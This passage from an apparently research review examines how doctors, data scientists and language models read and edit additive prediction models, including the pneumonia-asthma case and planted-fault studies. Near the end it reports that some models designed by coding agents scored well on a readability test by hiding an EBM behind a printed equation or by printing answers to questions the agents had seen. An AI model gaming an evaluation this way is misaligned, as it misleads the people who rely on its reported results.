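Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can interpret GA2Ms, but that this depends on how complex the functions are and does not hold for such a model as a whole. *NODE-GAM* (2021), which presents a GAM built from neural networks, cites the study as showing that GAMs are interpretable for doctors, without mentioning this qualification. The doctors in the study looked at only eight of the 68 functions, one at a time, and never had to combine them into a prediction for a patient.

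### What made the functions hard to read

The doctors' written comments point to several causes. In seven comments, doctors complained that the risk fluctuated with small changes in a measurement, and in seven, that a heatmap showed only a weak signal without sharp borders. Five comments were about intervals too narrow to find with the cursor, and five were about strange risks at very high or very low values.

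Software settings caused some of this. The program divided each feature into up to 256 intervals with roughly equal numbers of patients. Some intervals were too narrow to draw where patients were plentiful, and a single wide interval could give outliers an odd risk where patients were scarce. The researchers also drew curves and heatmaps on the same risk scale, which left large areas of the heatmaps looking almost blank. Fewer intervals and a separate scale for heatmaps would probably help.

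The features caused other difficulties. A standard deviation makes no sense for a patient's height, which doesn't change over 48 hours. The standard deviation of oxygen saturation makes more sense, but one doctor still found its graph hard to turn into a clinical judgement.

Overlapping features are harder to fix. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how conscious a patient is by adding up separate scores for eye opening, speech and movement. The model had a curve for each of these scores and another for the total. When a patient's movement score rises by a point, so does the total, and the predicted risk score changes by the sum of the changes in both curves. If the movement curve falls by 0.3 and the curve for the total rises by 0.2, better movement lowers the risk score by 0.1. A doctor who saw only the curve for the total would think that being more conscious raised the patient's risk.

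This is an obvious case of concurvity, and Hegselmann and colleagues point out that having to read a group of functions together contradicts the modularity of a GA2M. They noticed the problem while preparing the questionnaire. The questionnaire dealt with one function at a time, so it could not measure how well doctors cope with the problem.

The questionnaire also seems to give the wrong units for risk. It uses "log10-odds", but the researchers convert the model's constant, −2.48, to a probability of 7.7%, which is right only for natural logarithms. With base-10 logarithms, the probability would be 0.3%. A doctor who believed the label would think that an extra point multiplies the odds by 10 instead of 2.7. No question required anyone to convert a score to a probability, so the mistake should not have affected the test scores, but the study also did not test whether doctors can do this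 conversion.

### The price of a model that people can review

Hegselmann and colleagues kept the model small so that people could review it in a reasonable time. They used 34 features, based on two statistics for the whole 48 hours. An earlier team had used 714 features for the same prediction task, based on six statistics for each of seven time windows.

| Model | Features | Possible heatmaps | AUC |
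|---|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 714 | about 254,500 | 0.872 |
| Best neural network from the earlier team | Time series | – | 0.870 |
| GA2M | 34 | 561 | 0.852 |
| GA2M that the doctors reviewed | 34 | 34 | 0.850 |
| Logistic regression | 714 | None | 0.848 |
| Logistic regression | 34 | None | 0.794 |

With all the features, the GA2M was as accurate as the neural network. Making it reviewable lowered the AUC by 0.022, and almost all of this loss came from dropping features. Dropping most of the heatmaps lowered it by only 0.002. A second measure, which gives more weight to identifying the minority of patients who die, fell further, from 0.533 to 0.456.

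A GA2M with 68 graphs was about as accurate as a logistic regression with 714 coefficients. The GA2M is probably the better choice for a hospital that wants people to check the whole model, although each graph takes longer to check than a coefficient.

### Which functions to keep

The doctors hardly agreed at all on which functions belonged in the model. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

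alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. For the twelve doctors it was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10. If all of them had rejected the four functions that contradicted medical knowledge and kept the other four, alpha would have been 1.

Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question left so much open. They think the doctors applied different standards. Some included many functions and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others accepted only graphs that matched what they knew. If nine doctors had kept all eight functions and three had kept none, alpha would have been −0.08, even though the doctors might have agreed completely about which curves were medically wrong. The question combined judging a function with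 deciding what to do about it, so the result cannot show whether the doctors disagreed about the medicine or about what to do.

Doctors can agree about explanations when the question is easier. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians rated several ways of explaining a model's predictions, and alpha for their ratings was 0.71. But none of the displays showed a GAM, and the ratings were opinions about the displays. People can agree that a graph is clear without knowing whether it is accurate.

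In a follow-up study in Münster, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) trained an EBM to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it (*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*). Two senior physicians and the model's developer together reviewed all 80 curves and five heatmaps in the model. They agreed beforehand to look for unfair disparities in care, artefacts of data collection, contradictions of medical knowledge, and functions whose effect they could not interpret.

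The review took four hours, or about three minutes per function. At that pace, reviewing the 714 curves of the larger mortality model would take 36 hours, and reviewing all its possible heatmaps would take more than six years of full-time work. The team found problems with 33 functions and removed 18, including all five heatmaps, which the software had ranked as the most important functions in the model. The reviewers could see what the heatmaps contained but not what it implied for patients, because doctors rarely think about such combinations of features.

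Experts outside medicine can have the same difficulty. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes GA2Ms as accurate and transparent but notes that domain knowledge does not necessarily justify their explanations.

The team's most useful discovery was that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured the time blood takes to clot, which they realized by looking at histograms of the data. Curves based on earlier patients no longer applied, so the team removed five curves. Nobody had raised the problem before the review, and spotting it required both a visible model and people who knew how the hospital worked.

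Other decisions were less clear, because most functions had something wrong with them and the team struggled to decide which ones to remove. They removed a function only if the problem was obvious and affected many patients, and they expected other reviewers to decide differently. They kept a peak in risk at age 60 although they had no obvious explanation for it. They also noticed that they tended to make up explanations without clear evidence. When a function was harder to interpret, they relied more on the model, which is worrying because those functions need the most scrutiny.

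The review improved performance, as Hegselmann and colleagues state in their discussion, but only compared with the model that included heatmaps. The 80 curves alone had an AUC of 0.681. Adding the heatmaps reduced it to 0.646, and the review brought it back to 0.680. Leaving out the heatmaps would therefore have been enough to restore the AUC, and removing 13 curves as well made almost no difference to it. The curves for the blood test were removed because they would mislead in future, which is a good reason even if accuracy on past data stays the same.

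### How data scientists use shape plots

Data scientists often know more about models than doctors do but less about the subject being modeled. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built Gamut, an interactive display for GAMs, and watched twelve data scientists at Microsoft use it. Half of them had only a year of experience with machine learning. The display showed the shape functions with histograms of the data, a chart of how the contributions added up to a single prediction, and a table of all the cases.

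Each participant explored two models, on subjects such as house prices and heart disease, and successfully answered about ten prepared questions on each. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and the models had at most 36 features and no heatmaps. The researchers warned that the display would not work well with many more features.

Participants wanted such graphs for other reasons besides checking the model. Several used models mainly to learn about their data, which one called "a data digging process". Nearly all described using explanations to show clients or managers which features were predictive. One said that presenting a report means working out what to emphasize and what to minimize. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), an interview study, likewise found that practitioners often use interpretability to build trust between people in an organization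 as well as trust in a model. Someone preparing a graph to persuade a client has little incentive to look for its faults.

Less experienced participants preferred the chart for single predictions, more experienced ones used the curves more, and the most experienced moved easily between the two. One participant noticed that the many small contributions at the end of a chart added up to a substantial part of the prediction. People often look only at the top few features, and would miss this.

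Hohman and colleagues also saw that participants were eager to explain what the graphs showed without first asking whether it was correct. Because the study used the original data, with no known errors, the researchers could not count how often this misled anyone.

### Planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) made such a count possible by adding faults to the data. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts who earns more than $50,000.

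Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored a model in a programming notebook. Six had an EBM and its graphs, and the other five had a black-box model with graphs from SHAP, a popular tool for computing Shapley values. The questions directed them to the relevant features, and any sign of confusion or suspicion in an answer counted as finding the problem.

| Problem | What participants could notice | Found by |
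|---|---|---|
| Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | Predicted income spikes at 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" are the same | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features both record education and share its importance | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours come in ranges such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
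| Old data | A model from 1994 may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | 20 wrong predictions are not enough to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants did well on the last two problems, but these require general knowledge of machine learning more than careful reading of a graph. They succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts to find the four faults in the data, even with hints and generous marking. The counts combine both tools, so they do not show whether GAM users found more faults. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

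A GAM is supposed to expose errors like the spike at 38, and the graph did. One participant with the GAM saw the spike and reasoned, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The same person said of the tool, "It's very transparent, and that makes me trust it more". This participant read the graph correctly but took the spike as support for the model instead of as a sign of a problem in the data.

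### Over-trust in visible models

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. The survey used the same data, models and tools but showed fixed images of the graphs. GAM users answered multiple-choice questions about the graphs more accurately than SHAP users. They were also more confident that they understood the graphs and reported lower cognitive load.

This is good evidence that the GAM display was easier to read, but not that additivity was the reason, because the two groups saw different models and differently designed charts. Three of the researchers, Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, also help develop the GAM software. That is a reason for some caution about the comparison, but it makes the study's unflattering results more credible.

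About half of the participants saw manipulated displays. The researchers had rearranged the feature names in the overall ranking and in the charts for single predictions, so that the least important features appeared most important. Participants who saw these displays were less confident in the model, with GAM users more sceptical than SHAP users. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and no less willing to put the model to use. Few people in any group said they were suspicious. Across the survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model's readiness for use above neutral.

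Participants also had to describe what the graphs' axes represented. For the vertical axis of the shape plots and the similar SHAP plots, 1.9% gave an accurate description and 7.5% a partly accurate one. Another 43% only repeated the axis title, such as "Score", and 47.6% were wrong. Many who misunderstood the axes thought the scores were the model's predictions or people's actual outcomes. The survey took 44 minutes on average, and some respondents may have written as little as possible, so 1.9% probably understates what they knew. Even so, people can evidently find the right answer on a graph without being able to say what its numbers mean.

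An interpretability display may discourage people from investigating for themselves. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 119 practitioners answered questions about a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and about its data. A control group worked with ordinary machine-learning code and output. Two other groups also had fixed graphs, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. Participants with graphs spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group and were 17% less accurate.

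The researchers think this happened because people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and graphs quickly provide plausible answers. They had hoped that interactive displays would make people think harder, but participants who used them also settled for inaccurate answers, and put in more effort. The data scientists who tried Gamut could hardly imagine answering their questions without interaction, so enthusiasm for a feature is a poor measure of how much it helps. Because the main result pools GAM and SHAP users, it does not show how much harm the GAM's curves did on their own.

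The evidence is mixed on whether experience protects people from misunderstanding a model. In the survey of 197 people, those who had worked with machine learning for longer read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji et al., 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used SHAP on the Titanic data. The novices answered 80.9% of ten questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, with similar confidence. The gap is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points, so the groups may not differ, but the results give no sign that expertise helped.

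Novices and experts did work differently. Novices went through the SHAP plots thoroughly and used them to guide their exploration, whereas experts started with their own hypotheses and looked only at the plots they needed. The experts were therefore more critical but could miss details. These habits could easily affect how people read a GAM, although the study did not include one. None of the experts was older than 30, so the study provides little evidence about people with decades of experience.

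### Deciding what to change

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for redrawing a GAM's shape functions by hand. One of the physicians on the team had trained a GAM on 26,564 children's hospital visits to predict who needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its curve for body temperature peaked at 96°F, although there is no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be at higher risk than one at 95°F. The physician replaced the peak with a straight line.

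Several other dips in the curve, at high temperatures, made no medical sense either. The physician removed them, fearing that a child whose temperature fell within one might go untreated, and said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer." Chang and colleagues' comparison shows that smoothing a curve can also hide real structure, so this kind of edit is safe only if the physician is right about the dip.

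The choice of edit mattered too. For children who breathe faster than normal, the risk fluctuated as the rate rose. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau at moderately high rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't need treatment for sepsis. The team instead applied the smallest change that stopped the curve from falling in that range.

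The decision about blood pressure depended on a value judgment. Only 19 of 5,000 patients had readings more than 20 points below normal for their age, and most of these readings were probably errors. The team still raised the predicted risk for these patients because the physician considered a false alarm less harmful than a missed case of sepsis. In prostate cancer screening, where false positives can do more harm, Wang and colleagues would lean towards lowering the risk. A shape plot doesn't show which mistake is worse, so two doctors who interpret it the same way can still make opposite edits.

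Seven data scientists who used GAMs at work tried the program on a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. According to the curve for debt, applicants whose debt payments took up between 0% and 3% of their income became more likely to repay as that share rose. Five participants thought this made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. They disagreed about what to do:

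- One raised the score for low debt so that the curve would never rise with debt, and expected other features to account for inexperience.
- Another made the same edit because a model should not punish people for having no debt.
- A third kept the rise and smoothed out small bumps that looked like noise.
- A fourth was uncomfortable with raising the score and wanted to ask finance experts first.

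The list of suggested tasks had included raising the score for low debt, so participants might have edited less on their own. Some were also wary of editing in general. One preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, and another worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

Two finance participants already had to deal with odd curves at work, because US lenders must explain refusals to applicants. For them, a real pattern that is hard to justify over the phone is a problem even if it improves the predictions. Neither the sepsis project nor the loan exercise measured whether the edited models led to better decisions.

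## Errors found by inspecting additive models

In the best-known example supporting GAMs, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the records of pneumonia patients and found a graph showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. A hospital that used those predictions to decide whom to send home would have put people with asthma in danger.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and is safer for them. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

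Another method in the comparison produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than for other patients. This pattern was present in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But the project's goal was to predict risk before admission. If a hospital sent asthma patients home because of their low scores, those patients would miss the treatment that had made the scores low.

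The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried about similar patterns they could not see. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could correct this by changing one coefficient.

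Two decades later, Caruana, who had worked on the original project, returned to one of its datasets with new colleagues. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

On these data, the neural networks of the 1990s had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02, so the GA2M's graphs came with little or no loss of accuracy. One of the graphs showed the asthma pattern again. Caruana and colleagues proposed that an expert either delete the term, so that asthma no longer affects the score, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The expert cannot determine from the data how far to raise it, because most of the patients with asthma received intensive care.

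### The patterns that nobody noticed

The case shows that a visible term can let experts spot a dangerous pattern in an accurate model. It is weaker evidence about additive models in particular, since a list of rules exposed the pattern first. It also did not test whether a reader would find the pattern unprompted, because Caruana knew about it before the team fitted the additive model.

The GA2M contained two more such graphs. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) later estimated that, in the pneumonia data, asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and chest pain by more than 30%. The researchers of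 the 1990s had caught the asthma pattern but missed the other two, including the larger effect of chest pain. The logistic regression that they chose for its readability presumably had negative coefficients for both of those features.

The number of patterns still unnoticed is unknown, but larger models have more room for them. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms and was about as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784. They looked at three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk, rather than at the whole model. Reading every term would take more than 220 hours at the pace of the later review in Münster, which was about three minutes per function. Any of the unread terms could contain a pattern like the one for asthma.

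We also don't know whether an ordinary reader would have seen the problem. Asthma is an easy case, because most people would expect a lung disease to make pneumonia worse. Even so, people may explain away a surprising graph, as a data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study did with a planted spike in income at age 38.

Graphs can also reveal how people recorded the data. In the pneumonia model, the curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Hospitals had apparently treated such rates as normal and entered a zero, as they did for 91% of patients. The model therefore had no data on whether heart rate matters in that range, and a reader could mistake the flat curve for evidence that it doesn't.

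### Treatment effects at round numbers

Asthma is a yes/no feature. For a measurement such as a blood test, treatment can show up as a drop in the curve at the value where doctors begin treating patients, as Chang and colleagues suggested for blood pressure.

Lengerich and colleagues compared such drops with treatment records. They fitted EBMs to three sets of intensive-care records from one hospital, spanning about three decades. In all three, the predicted risk of death rises as blood sodium rises above the normal range, then falls once sodium passes 150 milliequivalents per litre. Patients above 155 have a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. In the newest records, doctors gave more water and electrolytes from about 150 onwards, which fits the explanation that treatment causes the drop.

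Creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function when it is high, has a similar curve. In the newest records, predicted risk is highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and drops sharply at higher levels. Use of continuous dialysis rises steeply at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that more patients with moderately high levels might benefit from the treatment.

These records make the treatment explanation much more credible than the curve's shape alone could. But dialysis does not seem to explain the whole creatinine curve, because risk does not start to fall at 3, where dialysis use first rises. Some patients with very high levels may also have had kidney failure for years and come to hospital for a less serious reason. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that proving a causal link would require prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time.

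They also automated the search for such patterns. To test for a jump, their program replaces the step in a shape function f with a sloping line between the neighbouring steps. It then compares how probable the observed outcomes are under the two versions:

T = log P(outcomes | f) − log P(outcomes | f with the step replaced)

A positive T favours a real jump. The program repeats the analysis on resampled data to measure how much T varies. The comparison is biased towards jumps unless it uses new patients, because f was fitted to the original data and the sloping line was not. This bias matters because tree-based GAMs can produce jumps even when the true risk is smooth, as Chang and colleagues showed in tests with known curves.

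A second test looks for curves that rise and then fall. It ignores curves that fall and then rise, because the low point is usually the healthy range. Neither test would help with asthma, because a yes/no feature has only two values. Recognizing that error takes medical knowledge of which value should have the higher risk.

### Editing the curves

Experts who find a bad pattern can correct it by hand with GAM Changer, the program that a physician used on the sepsis model. Users can select part of a curve and flatten, drag or delete it, replace it with a straight line, or force it to keep rising or falling. One panel shows how the edit changes accuracy, overall or for the affected patients. Another lists the features on which those patients differ most from everyone else. The program also keeps a history of edits, and users can undo any of them.

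Wang and colleagues used it to remove the effect of asthma from a pneumonia model. They also changed the age curve, where predicted risk fell sharply after 100 to the level of people about 30 years younger. The drop might come from the small number of patients that old, or people who live that long might be unusually robust. The physicians did not want to risk denying care to very old patients, so the team raised these patients' scores to match those of slightly younger people.

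This edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. It made the model wrongly predict death for two of them, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Even an edit that was wrong for all 28 would lower it by less than 0.006, so overall accuracy is a poor way to detect harmful edits. The list of features was more useful because it showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

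The seven data scientists who tried the program on a loan model rated its ease of use 6.14 out of 7 on average, and all gave it 7 for enjoyment. They were volunteers from the online forum of a GAM software library, and three used GAMs several times a week, so less committed users might be less enthusiastic. All seven had seen counterintuitive curves in their own work, and most had responded by changing the features and retraining.

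Removing a feature and retraining can make a dangerous pattern harder to find, because correlated features take over the removed feature's effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature changes the remaining graphs. Without the asthma feature, a retrained pneumonia model could still identify many of the same patients by their wheezing or chronic lung disease. Those features would then seem more protective, in graphs where fewer people would look for the problem.

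Editing a curve without retraining avoids that problem because the other terms stay the same, but it can leave part of the unwanted effect in the model. If the model has divided the effect of intensive care between asthma and wheezing, deleting the asthma term leaves the part assigned to wheezing.

The result is worse when two curves cancel each other out. In model C from the clinic example, each medicine adds 0.60 to the score and each prescription subtracts 0.50. A doctor who sees that prescriptions seem to prevent falls might sensibly delete that curve. Suppose the average patient has three medicines on three prescriptions. Before the edit, a patient with six of each scores 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 above average, which is a reasonable prediction. After the edit, the same patient scores 3 × 0.60 = 1.80 above average, so the predicted odds of a fall are 4.5 times as high. GAM Changer would probably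 list medicines as a related feature, but the doctor would still have to realize that the two curves depend on each other.

### Language models as readers

The shape functions of an EBM are lists of intervals and values, so a language model can read them as text. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) presented a program that gives GPT-4 one graph at a time and asks it to describe the graph and point out anything surprising. The program then gives GPT-4 these descriptions and asks it to summarize the whole model.

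The additive form made this possible at the time. The text of the pneumonia model was 43,592 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which exceeded GPT-4's limit of about 32,000, but the longest single graph needed only 2,345. Current models can process far longer texts, so shorter inputs are no longer much of a reason to prefer a GAM.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, measured how well two language models read 31 such graphs.

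| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the value at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognize a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly described 9 of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling, though most of the nine nearly fit that description. When asked for surprises in the pneumonia model, it pointed out that risk falls at very high creatinine levels and suggested that sparse data or more aggressive care might be the cause. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful. The pneumonia data have never been public, but GPT-4 could have learned about treatment effects in them from published papers.

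Bordt and colleagues altered some of the graphs to check that GPT-4 was reading them and not relying on memory. In a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now raised the chance of survival, and called this counterintuitive. But it suggested that other variables might explain the result and did not conclude that the graph was wrong. The researchers also flipped the graphs in a model of iris flowers upside down. GPT-4 described the false relationships accurately but recommended only general further checks. Some of the data scientists in earlier studies were similarly better at reading graphs than at judging them.

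The researchers also missed one of GPT-4's mistakes. Asked about the average risk of an 82-year-old pneumonia patient, GPT-4 found the correct entry for age, 0.29, and converted it to a 57.2% chance of death. Lengerich and colleagues call this correct because the entry and the arithmetic are right, but the calculation leaves out the model's constant. About 11% of the patients died, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.1. Adding 0.29 gives −1.8, or a risk of around 14%. The team included two developers of the EBM software, so even experts can mistake a single term for a prediction.

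### Scoring models for machine readers

AI agents that analyse data usually see a model as printed text. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, developed a score for how readable that text is. They fit a model to artificial data, give the printout to a language model and ask a question about the fitted model, such as what it predicts for a certain input, how a change would affect the prediction, or which input would produce a given output. The score is the share of questions the language model answers correctly. The main results come from GPT-4o's answers to 157 questions that played no part in designing new models.

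| Model | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 69% |
| Small decision tree | 66% |
| EBM | 49% |
| TabPFN, a black box | 17% |

PyGAM, a package for spline GAMs, also ranks near the bottom. Singh and colleagues note that the printouts of EBMs and PyGAM get longer with more data, while a short equation stays short. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, the EBM's score fell to about zero. They found that such drops often occurred because GPT-5.4 declined to answer when the text lacked the information it needed, while GPT-4o guessed. A full set of EBM tables contains everything needed for a prediction, so the EBM's printout was probably incomplete. Its score is therefore weak evidence against additive models.

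Singh and colleagues then had coding agents design new models that would predict well and score highly. One of these, SmartAdditive, is a GAM that prints a single coefficient for any feature whose curve is nearly straight and a table for the rest. It scores 73%. An additive model can therefore be as readable to a machine as linear regression if it is printed as suitable text.

Another new model, HingeEBM, scores 71% by printing a linear equation and hiding an EBM that corrects the equation's errors. In one example, the true effect of a feature is 0.3 per unit below zero and 1.5 per unit above it, but the printed equation has a single slope of 1.54. At −2, the equation gives a contribution of about −3.1, while the true value is −0.6. The hidden EBM can correct the prediction, but a reader of the equation would not know that. HingeEBM is not transparent, yet it scores well on a test where an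 ordinary EBM, which is structurally transparent, scores poorly. Some other designs printed answers to the questions that the agents had seen during development.

### From machine readers to human ones

A language model's score on a predictive model is weak evidence of how well people would read that model. In Abdul and colleagues' experiment, people answered what-if questions most accurately with the full GAM and least accurately with the linear model, the reverse of the order in Singh and colleagues' table. The tasks were not identical, but the formats explain much of the difference. A person can see the overall shape of a curve with hundreds of steps at a glance, whereas a language model given the curve as text has to work through hundreds of numbers. An equation is short, but people have to do the multiplication. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their score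 measures interpretability for humans.

Audits by language models could still change who needs to understand a predictive model and whether that model needs to be a GAM. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to look for faults in 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. The models included EBMs, logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks. GPT-6 Astra saw no graphs or coefficients and could only request predictions for patients it made up. Liu and Yang had planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited each flawed model three times and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits.

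Finding these flaws therefore did not require a visible structure. But the flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds to look for. A program written specifically for those kinds found all 24. The experiment does not show whether GPT-6 Astra, like the readers of the asthma rule, would discover a danger that nobody had thought to describe.

It also reported many problems that were too minor to matter. Liu and Yang set a test in advance, and 60% of the 1,089 reports they could check failed it. Most of the failed reports described something the model really did, but the effect was small. EBMs drew the most reports, 22.5 per audit compared with 4.1 for neural networks, because their curves are full of small steps.

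Unexpected relationships were even less reliable as facts about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 in the models without planted flaws. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the stroke trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of features. Some real but weak relationships may have failed the test because it required a clear result in the new data. Even so, a surprising bump in a shape plot will probably disappear in new patients unless other evidence supports it.

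A program can check whether a reported pattern exists in the model, and new data can show whether it exists in patients, but neither can establish whether the pattern is acceptable for a particular use. The asthma graph was right about who would die under usual hospital care, but it was dangerous to use it to decide who needed that care. Whoever decides how a hospital uses the predictions has to understand this difference. If a program searched the model and reported the problem, that person might need to read only the asthma graph and not the other 55.
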